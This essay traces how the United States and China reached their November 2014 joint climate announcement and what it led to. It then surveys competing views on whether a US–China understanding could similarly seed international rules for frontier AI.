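# The 2014 US–China climate announcement as a model for an AI agreement

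## What the United States and China announced in November 2014

On 12 November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping issued the US–China Joint Announcement on Climate Change, a short statement, in Beijing. Their countries were the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, and each president set out how far his country intended to limit its emissions after 2020. They also committed to work together toward a global climate agreement at a conference in Paris the following year. That conference produced the Paris Agreement, which almost every country adopted. Because the announcement was an understanding between two rivals and was soon followed by a nearly universal agreement, people outside climate policy now refer to it too, including people who want governments to agree on rules for artificial intelligence.

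### The climate convention and its two lists

Governments negotiate about climate change under a 1992 treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). According to the United Nations, more than 140 states drafted it in under seventeen months and opened it for signature at a summit in Rio de Janeiro that June. It had grown to 198 parties by January 2026, when the United States became the first country to announce that it would withdraw, as *What Is the UNFCCC* notes. The parties meet once a year at a Conference of the Parties (COP). The convention contains aims and general duties but few specific obligations, so most of the hard bargaining has taken place at these conferences.

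The climate treaty sorts countries by their position in 1992. According to UNFCCC's *Parties & Observers*, Annex I lists the industrialised countries that then belonged to the OECD, a club of rich economies, along with Russia, the Baltic states and several countries of central and eastern Europe. The OECD members on the list must also help pay for poorer countries' efforts. China and most of the developing world are "non-Annex I". The sorting follows the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which holds that all countries must act on climate but rich countries owe more. The IPCC (2007), the UN's scientific panel on climate, reads Article 3.1 of the treaty as giving developed countries the lead in cutting emissions. China has long defended the principle on the grounds that most of the warming so far comes from two centuries of fossil fuel burning in Europe and the United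 States, and that the average Chinese person still emitted far less than the average American.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle in its strictest form. According to UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, 37 industrialised countries and the European Community took on binding targets, which averaged a five per cent cut from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012, while developing countries took on none. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy from 2009 to 2016, said in an interview, Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), that the protocol failed in Washington because it set no date for fast-growing developing countries to start accepting targets. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had dealt with the same problem by giving developing countries broadly similar duties to rich ones after a ten-year delay. A few months before Kyoto, the US Senate had passed a resolution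 against any climate agreement that would harm the economy or leave out developing countries, and in 2001 George W. Bush took the United States out of the process. Stern estimated that Kyoto ended up covering about a quarter of world emissions. Around 2006 China, which had no Kyoto target, overtook the United States as the largest emitter.

At Copenhagen in December 2009, governments tried to conclude a new agreement that included every country, but developing countries would not accept legally binding targets, and the United States would not accept them unless developing countries did too. Leaders put together a political accord at the last moment, but the full conference could not agree to adopt it and only "took note" of it.

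Governments then gave themselves until the Paris conference of December 2015 to try again. Before the conference, each country would publish an "intended nationally determined contribution" describing the action it planned to take after 2020. Negotiators at Warsaw in 2013 had replaced the word "commitments" in earlier drafts with "contributions" (Forest Trends, *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal*, 2014).

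### How the two governments reached agreement

The United States and China had been at odds over climate policy for about twenty years when, in 2013, they began to cooperate on smaller climate issues. John Kerry, the new Secretary of State, and the Chinese state councillor Yang Jiechi set up a joint working group on issues such as vehicle emissions and electricity grids. That June, Obama and Xi met at the Sunnylands estate in California and agreed to pursue cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), potent greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to The Irrawaddy, American officials later told reporters that they saw the HFC deal as a sign of a broader openness in China.

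In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what should come next. Someone on Stern's staff suggested that the two countries jointly announce their targets for Paris when Obama went to Beijing in November for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would agree. He thought Beijing, concerned about its standing among developing countries, might not want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States.

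*How a deal was sealed*, a magazine report by Goodell, gives the fullest account of what followed. Goodell travelled with the American delegation that summer and drew heavily on Stern and on John Podesta, Obama's counsellor at the White House. In February Stern telephoned Xie Zhenhua from Seoul. Xie was China's chief climate negotiator and vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that writes the country's five-year plans. Stern told him that a sufficiently ambitious deal would build momentum for Paris, and Xie was interested but careful. Kerry raised the idea with Xi and other leaders in Beijing a few days later. Podesta remembered the response as politely curious but not eager. The visit produced a joint statement on 15 February, published by China's Foreign Ministry (2014), in which the two governments agreed to share information about their plans for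 limiting emissions after 2020.

The secret talks almost certainly began in 2014, although King's *Stern discipline*, a profile written on the eve of the Paris conference, dates them to February 2013. King takes Stern's description of the phone call from Goodell's report, which was written a month after the announcement and places the call in February 2014. Stern also dated the talks to 2014 in the Georgetown University interview and, a decade after the event, in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)*. The working group does date from 2013, and Kerry, in an article carried by Scoop, traced the whole effort to its creation, which may explain King's date.

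In March Obama sent Xi a private letter about North Korea's nuclear programme and the territorial disputes in the South China Sea. He also used it to press for a climate agreement. Podesta summed up the proposal as an offer that would be meaningful if both countries made serious contributions after 2020.

A letter could not remove China's main objection, which was that the country with the longer history of emissions should move first. Obama had little to show because a bill to limit carbon dioxide had failed in the Senate in 2010. Congress was not going to pass another, so he had to rely on what he could order under existing law. In June 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, a set of rules for existing power plants that would cut the power sector's emissions to 30% below their 2005 level by 2030. According to Goodell, this gave the American negotiators their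 first solid evidence that they were serious, although the rules still had to survive the courts.

Kerry, Podesta and Stern flew to Beijing in July for the annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue. The day before it opened, Podesta, Stern and the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, met their Chinese counterparts at the Diaoyutai guesthouse to work through what various levels of reduction would cost. The Chinese side thought a deal was possible, but not before 2015. The Americans wanted it sooner because an early announcement would give them more influence over the Paris talks. They went home gloomy, and Stern still did not know even what kind of target China had in mind. He wondered aloud to Goodell whether it would be a cap on carbon, a cap on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

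In the first week of September, Obama sent the second letter, two pages on what the leaders could deliver in November, centred on the joint climate announcement. Later that month Xi stayed away from a UN climate summit in New York, which some observers read as a bad sign. Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli went instead and asked to see Obama. According to Goodell, Zhang told the president that Xi had decided to do the deal and wanted to announce it around the time of the APEC summit. Xie told the Chinese magazine Caixin, in an interview published in English as ChinaFile's *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*, that Zhang carried two messages from Xi, an invitation to Beijing and a call to strengthen climate cooperation and set goals for the years after 2020. In the American account, China was answering Obama's letters, while in Xie's the proposal seems to have come from Xi. According to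 the USC Center on Public Diplomacy, a State Department official identified a different turning point, Kerry's lunch with Yang Jiechi on Boston Harbor on 18 October. But Zhang had already brought Xi's decision to New York by then, so the lunch can at most have helped with the terms.

The two sides revealed their numbers only in the last week of October, when Podesta and Stern met Xie and others at the National Development and Reform Commission. China offered to stop the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. The Americans had hoped for an earlier year, but the Chinese told them that the Standing Committee, the innermost circle of the Communist Party leadership, had already approved 2030. *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015), a digest of Chinese commentary on the deal, reports Xie's later account of how the date was chosen. Several think-tanks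 had estimated that China's emissions would peak between 2025 and 2035, or in 2040 if the government did nothing special, and the central government combined their work and settled on 2030. The American figure also combined technical estimates with political judgment. Officials added up the reductions they expected under existing law, then estimated what Obama might still achieve by executive action before leaving office.

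Xie maintained that each country had drawn up its target independently and that the targets were not negotiable. Stern recalled that each side had to be comfortable with the other's proposal, since neither president would want to be associated with a weak pledge. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because nothing in the record shows either government changing its headline target at the other's request. The governments did bargain over how much of China's plan would become public and over the language around the targets, but Podesta and Stern left Beijing without a deal on either point.

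Xie also considered foreign pressure less important than domestic pressure. Heavy smog had made pollution impossible for city dwellers to ignore, and the leadership already wanted to move the economy away from growth that depended on heavy use of natural resources. An emissions target gave it a way to force that change.

A week before the summit, the teams were still negotiating by telephone and email. Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn’t* (2014) describes them as continuing while the crew readied Air Force One, and it was unclear until shortly before take-off whether the two countries would make the announcement jointly. By Goodell's account, they settled the last points of substance the day before the summit began. Xie recalled that the text became final only on the day of the announcement. Nothing had leaked in about nine months of talks.

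### The text

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) sets out the two countries' targets in just one of its eight numbered paragraphs, the third. The United States "intends to achieve" an economy-wide cut in emissions of 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and to make "best efforts" to reach 28%. China "intends to achieve the peaking of CO2 emissions around 2030", to make best efforts to peak early, and to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its primary energy consumption to around 20% by 2030. Primary energy includes the fuel used in vehicles and furnaces, so this last target covers much more than electricity. Both governments also said they intended to become more ambitious over time.

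The American target is an absolute cut in greenhouse gas emissions from a known past level. The Chinese target covers only carbon dioxide, and it sets a date for emissions to peak but no limit on how high they may rise before then. Stern had accepted the reasoning for such a difference since before Copenhagen. A mature economy can sensibly promise to emit less than it does now, whereas a country growing by 9 or 10% a year can only promise to emit less than it otherwise would, which may be just as hard.

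The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) shows how much effort the targets required. The United States already had a goal of cutting emissions to about 17% below 2005 levels by 2020, and to meet the new target it would have to raise its average pace of reduction from 1.2% a year to between 2.3% and 2.8%. China would have to build another 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030, which was more than the capacity of all its coal-fired plants at the time and close to the total generating capacity of the United States. China had never before agreed to a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions. The two countries produced around 45% of the world's carbon dioxide, according to China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014), so even loosely worded targets covered much of the problem.

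In the second paragraph, Obama and Xi promised to work with each other and with other governments so that the Paris conference would produce a protocol, another legal instrument or "an agreed outcome with legal force". This wording left the type of document open, but the outcome was to apply to all parties to the convention, unlike the Kyoto targets. In the fourth paragraph, the two governments said they hoped that announcing their targets early would "inject momentum" into the negotiations and encourage other countries to announce theirs, preferably by the end of March 2015. The presidents also resolved to spend the coming year removing the main obstacles to an agreement, a promise that Stern still singled out as important in the NewsChina interview ten years later.

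The rest of the text is mostly about practical cooperation. The governments renewed funding for their joint Clean Energy Research Center and agreed to work on phasing down HFCs. They also planned a meeting of low-carbon cities, a large carbon storage project in China, and a separate pilot project to produce fresh water by injecting carbon dioxide into deep, salty aquifers.

### What each side conceded, and what neither promised

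Podesta and Stern had worried in October that a 2030 peak alone would look like permission for China to pollute freely for sixteen years while the United States made expensive cuts. They therefore wanted China to announce a 20% goal for non-fossil energy as well. China had already adopted that goal internally but hesitated to publish it, and agreeing to do so was one of its final concessions. China also accepted the phrase about trying to peak early and a sentence placing both countries' actions within a longer transition to low-carbon economies. The White House fact sheet used the stronger term "deep decarbonization", which does not appear in the joint text.

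In return, the Americans accepted a principle they had resisted for years. Under the announcement, the Paris agreement would reflect common but differentiated responsibilities and "respective capabilities", the idea that countries should act according to their means. *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* sets out the views of analysts at China's National Centre for Climate Strategy, who regarded this as their side's main gain and worth more than any number. They wrote that a boat on the right course can always speed up. The Americans also gained something from the words that followed, "in light of different national circumstances". As King explains, this addition meant that a country's contribution need not depend on the list of rich countries drawn up in 1992. That list had exempted China, the world's largest emitter.

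China also insisted on the word "around" in "around 2030." Xie defended it as realistic, saying the government would try to get there sooner but would not promise what it might be unable to deliver.

Critics in the United States thought the deal was lopsided. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it "the most one-sided deal since Manhattan sold for $24". The complaint has some force when applied to the peak target alone, which allows China's emissions to grow until about 2030, but it does not account for the energy target. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse replied that nobody can build 1,000 gigawatts of clean power in one night at the end of 2029. China would therefore have to start work straight away. Some Chinese experts thought their own government had promised too much.

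None of this was legally binding. The two governments "intend", "hope" and make "best efforts"; the text has no clause on ratification, no penalty for missing a target and no procedure for one side to check the other's emissions. Goodell calls the targets voluntary, and *U.S. and China Sign Symbolic Emissions Plan*, Spetalnick and Martina's same-day Reuters report from Beijing, described the plan as "largely symbolic". Each target did have some support in domestic law. Xie told Caixin that China would write its goals into successive five-year plans, which the national legislature approves, and that this would make them binding domestically. But that obligation falls on Chinese local authorities and companies, and gives the United States no claim against China. The American target relied on regulations that a later president could cancel, as Donald Trump did with the power-plant rules. David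 Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Goodell in 2014 that it was not yet clear whether this was an American climate agreement or only an Obama one.

### The Paris Agreement and the interest from AI

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, is a treaty under the UNFCCC that applies to rich and poor countries alike. The MIT Climate Portal describes its approach as pledge and review. Each country sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution, and must report regularly on its emissions and progress under common accounting rules. Every five years it must submit a new contribution that is supposed to go further than the last. UNFCCC's *Key aspects of the Paris Agreement* lists pledging and reporting among the treaty's requirements for all parties, but a country that misses its target faces no penalty. Paris therefore binds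 nearly all countries to a procedure, rather than binding a few dozen to specific targets as Kyoto did. The 2014 announcement had already taken this approach on a small scale by publishing two self-chosen targets together, and the White House promised to submit the American one to the UNFCCC as its formal contribution by the end of March 2015.

People concerned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, cite the announcement because they see a similar situation in AI. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models. The two governments distrust each other, and opponents of restraint in each country can argue that holding back would only help the other. American opponents of climate action had long argued similarly that cuts at home were pointless while China did nothing, and the 2014 announcement made that argument harder to sustain.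 An agreement among many countries followed thirteen months later. If the announcement helped bring about that agreement, the United States and China could start on AI by themselves, with modest, voluntary promises, and still hope to end up with rules that most of the world accepts.

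## The main views on whether AI could follow the same path

The United States and China held their first official talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks then lapsed until May 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume them. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

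Commentators disagree about what such talks could lead to. Some want the two countries to reach an understanding that other countries can build on. Others also want an understanding but would not model it on climate diplomacy. A more sceptical group sees China's record on shared problems, including climate, as a warning. A fourth group would rather start with many countries than with two.

Few of these writers mention the 2014 announcement. Yaqi Li, a recent international relations graduate, comes closest in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest. Li cites the "Obama–Xi joint declarations" on climate as an example of cooperation that depended too much on leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew his support. The other writers refer to climate cooperation in general, to the Paris Agreement and the UN climate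 conferences, or to other precedents.

### The two leading AI powers should agree first

One argument for starting with the United States and China is that few countries build frontier AI. According to The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026), the two house 90% of the world's frontier computing power, which makes them the only countries with real power to regulate it. In 2014 they produced around 45% of the world's carbon dioxide. By this rough measure, an understanding between them on AI would cover much more of the problem than their climate announcement did.

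Scott Singer co-directs work on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, which published his *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) the day before the two presidents met in Beijing that May. Singer argues that American models have already found software flaws that experts had missed for decades and that Chinese models will soon have similar abilities. People anywhere can misuse a model from any country, so neither government can contain the danger alone. Even together they cannot contain it, because some of the most useful precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to apply worldwide. But Singer thinks the global effort requires the two countries to "build the foundation for everyone else."

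Singer wants that foundation to be narrow, beginning with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. The governments would not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the risk. Singer rejects a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would relax its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments, and thinks a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable.

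Singer also explains why talks might go better than they did in Geneva. The Americans sent technical experts there to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. Since then China has invested more in safety research. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said its results resembled Anthropic's. Singer's order of events matches the one that admirers of the 2014 announcement describe, but Singer never mentions climate and argues entirely from the nature of AI.

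In *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing calls climate governance "an obvious example, where past China–U.S. cooperation has had global effects." Sun does not name the 2014 announcement or the Paris Agreement, and mentions this past cooperation only after making the main argument, that many global initiatives cannot succeed without the two countries' economic weight, technology and political influence. Other states, including many developing ones, expect both powers to provide public goods and some stability, but do not want to take sides between them.

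Sun would start with AI and nuclear weapons. Automated systems can speed up decisions and give governments new ways to misread an adversary, and China and the United States already agree that humans must control nuclear decisions. They could take this principle to the other nuclear states and work out rules on human control and the risk of escalation. Neither government is likely to endorse a formal "G2", in which the two powers jointly lead the world, but in practice they would become "joint agenda-setters". Sun thinks this would suit both, because China often says that major powers should provide leadership and the Trump administration wants to present itself as favouring restraint and peace. They don't need to share values or return to the closer relations of earlier decades. Another essay from Tsinghua University CISS applies the idea to education, retraining and access to digital infrastructure,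 where US–China dialogue could offer "useful reference points" for other countries.

These proposals do not explain why other countries would follow. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) suggested that serious talks between the United States and China could have a "galvanizing effect" on deadlocked international efforts such as the UN's expert group on AI. Obama and Xi expressed a similar hope in 2014, saying that early targets might "inject momentum" into the climate negotiations.

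In 2025, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman proposed a stronger incentive for other countries to join. *The one danger that should unite the US and China* draws on the ideas of Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. Friedman and Mundie want the two countries to build a "trust adjudicator" into every AI system to check each action before the system takes it. The adjudicator would apply the written laws of the country concerned and, where no law existed, widely shared principles such as honesty and respect for human life. Three working groups would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy of bringing in other countries. Any country that wanted to trade with the US and China or connect to their AI systems would have to accept the same rules. Outsiders would therefore risk losing access to the two largest AI markets, a penalty that the 2014 announcement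 did not contain. As in the climate comparison, the US and China would act first and other countries would follow, but Friedman and Mundie took the working groups from American–Soviet arms control.

The scenario closest in form to the 2014 announcement is in an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which describes one way that rules could spread from two countries to many. It begins with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese heads of state renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Other states would join later. The appendix presents the scenario as hypothetical and explicitly not as a recommendation.

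Those who see climate cooperation as a model for AI can cite favourable accounts of what the two countries achieved. Dialogue Earth's *As the US steps back, China must step up on climate leadership* credits their cooperation with political alignment behind the Paris Agreement, the Kigali amendment on HFCs and a deal on aviation emissions. On this account, the two countries used their size and political importance to mobilise others. In a 2015 speech quoted in Truthout's *US-China Climate Cooperation Could Reduce Tensions and Military Expenditures*, Obama similarly claimed that the 2014 announcement had encouraged "dozens and dozens" of other nations to set targets.

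The claim that cooperation between two rivals brings in everyone else often appears beside a weaker one, that rivals can cooperate. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists climate change, the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation as problems on which states with very different world views have worked together. These examples show that rivals can cooperate, but a person could accept that and still doubt that everyone else would join them.

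### A bilateral understanding on a different model

Many people who favour a US–China understanding on AI see a better model for it outside climate diplomacy, usually in the Cold War. Most of them do not argue against the climate comparison.

In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), Wharton School professor Kevin Werbach compares frontier AI safety to the dangers that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reduce. The two rivals were able to cooperate on preventing accidental nuclear escalation, restraining the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting chemical and biological ones because both agreed that, for instance, a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating. Werbach thinks the United States and China similarly share an interest in preventing AI systems from acting in ways their creators did not intend. He expects agreement to be hard on many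 dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown flaws to exploit in an enemy's software or recruiting spies through highly persuasive messages, because they have military or intelligence value and neither government is likely to give them up.

The preference for arms control is older than the current talks. *The Imperative of a US-China Accord on AI* (China-US Focus, 2023) proposed a bilateral agreement that would draw on arms treaties, especially the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. More recently, Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, takes a similar approach in *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026). He proposes a channel for reporting incidents that involve AI in military command systems, similar to the crisis hotlines of the 1960s. Each side would have its own reason to use it, because neither would benefit from a catastrophic failure on the other's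 soil.

Andrade also argues that governments could enforce rules on AI more easily than they enforced recent trade restrictions. Tariffs on Chinese goods affected some 50,000 exporters, many of which shifted their supply chains to other countries. Perhaps two dozen organisations in the United States and China develop frontier AI, and most have close ties to their governments. Andrade would have them test each model before release against three limits: no AI system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. But enforcement will become harder as companies publish more powerful models that anyone can download and run privately.

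Another group thinks that both climate diplomacy and arms control set expectations too high. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) insist that the new dialogue should be a regular exchange between experts from the two governments, not a negotiation. The experts would compare how they test models and reduce the dangers they find, concentrating on cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side's precautions would depend on the other's promises. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's preference for open-source AI, although the experts could discuss how to make open-source models safer.

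Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander consider the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the best precedent. Each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control of the weapons. The two sides negotiated when and where to say so, but not the policy itself. This closely resembles the 2014 climate targets, which, according to Xie Zhenhua, each country drew up independently and neither would negotiate. The resemblance is incomplete, since the Americans did press China to publish its energy goal. MacCarthy and Schonander never mention climate, but what they describe looks more like the 2014 announcement than like a Cold War treaty.

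They also foresee other countries joining, but not in the way Singer or Friedman do. The dialogue could become a network of specialist officials, like the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which several governments set up in November 2024 without China. They say it should remain "rigidly non-regulatory", and any proposal for global rules should go through a separate forum. The habit of sharing technical information would therefore be what spreads from two countries to many. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, told The Economist that this might help even without promises, because officials who read the same technical papers may each decide on sensible measures.

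The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, agrees that the two sides do not need to trust each other but wants them to attempt more. Its paper *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models. It argued that a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and that Beijing probably considers a rushed American model the most likely source of such a disaster. China would therefore have a selfish reason to ask how Washington controls its companies. The paper also recommended an emergency "red phone", an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group and a joint statement by the presidents, and it called on both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under human control. The United States might gain from publishing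 some of its research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer.

For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled seven former officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or in AI safety work. They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for both chance of progress and importance. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined the two ratings, the leading topics included AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and risks from non-state actors. The poll had only thirteen respondents, many of them Kimmel's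 contacts, so it cannot show what experts in general believe, but it suggests that experience of negotiating with China lowers expectations.

Kimmel doubts the arms-control model too. Beijing may regard a proposal to pause AI training, or to declare how much computing power each side has, as a covert way to hold China back. China is building up its nuclear forces and appears unwilling to negotiate limits while it is behind. Kimmel thinks sharing information on a few well-chosen risks could still lead to more ambitious arrangements.

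Li's specific objection to the climate model is that it relies too much on governments to keep cooperation going. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks on AI, funded by private foundations. The talks continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Participants produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, and Li hopes such work will be ready for officials to use when relations improve.

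### Beijing uses cooperation for its own ends

Some American critics object to the climate precedent because they distrust China as a partner. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, made this case in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). They accept that countries need to cooperate on shared problems and have often done so successfully, as in space research and the treaty banning landmines. But they say the case for cooperation fails if one side acts in bad faith and uses the other's cooperation to gain a competitive advantage.

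De la Bruyère and Picarsic's main example is nuclear power. In 2006 China signed an agreement that put a reactor design by the American company Westinghouse at the centre of its nuclear programme. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from the company, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. They also accuse Beijing of helping North Korea evade UN sanctions that China had voted for, and of withholding information at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

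De la Bruyère and Picarsic contrast China's "endless COP pledges" with the record number of coal plants it was starting to build and operate in 2023. They add that coal power and forced labour helped China dominate the solar industry, so it profited from a problem it had promised to help solve. They criticise Chinese climate promises in general and do not discuss the 2014 announcement. They expect the same pattern in AI, with Beijing offering cooperation on safety in exchange for American technology and data, helping to write rules that slow American companies, breaking those rules, and then asking for further concessions to comply. They therefore want democratic countries with market economies to set the standards.

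Chris McGuire's version of the argument depends less on China's character and more on its position. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States in AI and argues that China believes it can catch up. As long as China believes this, McGuire argues, it will worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. It will use safety talks to seek access to technology, as it did in Geneva, and will refuse any limit that prevents it from closing the gap.

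McGuire adds that China has never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial before the crisis, but agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. McGuire also doubts that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a good model, because it required no restraint in AI development and probably concerned the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

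McGuire would therefore reverse the order that Singer and Sun recommend. Washington would first tighten its export controls until the American lead grows to eighteen or twenty-four months. McGuire argues that Chinese leaders would then have reason to fear American AI and to want limits on it, even if they had to accept limits on their own. They would also be more likely to comply, because the United States could detect and punish cheating. The alternatives, in McGuire's view, are to help China catch up and hope for the best, or to wait for a disaster. McGuire supports a dialogue in the meantime, as long as it deals only with safety and does not affect the export controls.

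Similar doubts are common in American politics and don't follow party lines. Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks in May 2026. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, questioned whether China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Andy Kim, also a Democrat, was open to them but wanted more details, and the Republican James Lankford supported them. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's stated concern about AI safety was a performance intended "to make the Americans look bad".

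American diplomats also complained to the magazine that China uses dialogue for political gain, citing its decision to end climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. This example is more directly relevant to AI than the coal plants are. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat the earlier AI talks much as it had treated climate talks, as a support for the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as a security matter. After China and the United States both took part in the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, a foreign policy expert in Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together* similarly suggested that AI and climate could become "new ballast stones" for the relationship. If Beijing does value the talks for that reason, it can also suspend them when the relationship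 deteriorates.

Some supporters of dialogue concede much of this. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) accepted that Beijing might well use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls, but thought the nuclear statement showed that limited agreements were still possible. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 Xi and Obama promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets, a promise that did not last and that neither side could enforce. Kimmel still argues that such failures do not rule out cooperation on dangers to both countries.

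Chinese officials are also suspicious of Washington. In 2026, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country, according to a column carried by Jewish World Review. Tong Zhao of Carnegie told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically stronger country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century have made officials afraid of accepting permanent second place.

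### Rules should come from a wider group of countries

Other writers would not wait for the two governments to settle their differences. Several take the Paris Agreement as a model but leave out the US–China understanding that came before it.

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* gives the main reason for choosing Paris over Kyoto as a model, which is that letting countries choose their own targets probably persuaded more of them to take part. A similar AI treaty could include governments with widely different approaches to regulation, such as those of the United States, China and the European Union. It would also show that broad diplomacy is still possible despite rivalry between great powers.

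The article acknowledges that countries that choose their own targets can choose weak ones, and that governments may hesitate to criticise others for failures they share. The United States and China may also be less willing to restrain themselves in AI than in climate. For these reasons, most experts who compare the two fields prefer to start with a scientific body like the IPCC. The article does not mention the 2014 announcement, but it describes occasional American–Chinese collaboration at the UN and at AI summits as a hopeful sign.

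Jared Perlo, a policy researcher, is more critical of the climate process but draws a more urgent conclusion from it. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compares the COPs with the international AI summits that began at Bletchley in Britain in 2023. At the first COP, in 1995, governments agreed that existing efforts were inadequate and began working towards binding commitments, although a firm scientific consensus was still years away. Perlo thinks that today's disagreements among AI experts don't justify delay either. But it took twenty-one COPs to produce the Paris Agreement, whose emissions targets are not binding, and he argues that AI is developing too quickly to repeat that process. He wants governments to start serious talks on enforceable agreements at the next summit, and suggests they could draft text in advance so that it is ready if severe risks become real.

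Perlo also blames Kyoto's negotiators for misjudging how American politicians would react to China's exemption, a mistake that a broad AI process would have to avoid. Perlo admits the comparison has limits, because climate talks never involved such intense national security fears, and Brazil, India and Russia can greatly affect emissions but will probably never dominate AI.

Some wider agreements on AI have already grown in stages. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 28 participants, including the United States, China and the European Union, supported a declaration at Bletchley in 2023. More than 60 endorsed another at the Paris summit in February 2025, though the United States and Britain refused to sign it. In 2023 the United States also launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, and the states that joined it set up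 three working groups the following year. None of these efforts depended on a prior deal between Washington and Beijing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has also opened a legally binding AI convention to non-member countries.

The Chinese government favours a broad process, at least officially. According to The Economist, China began calling for a UN body on AI soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and wants rich countries to share the technology with poor ones. In 2026 it launched a World AI Cooperation Organization. American officials prefer to deal with China directly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The two governments therefore disagree about the order of negotiations as well as their content.

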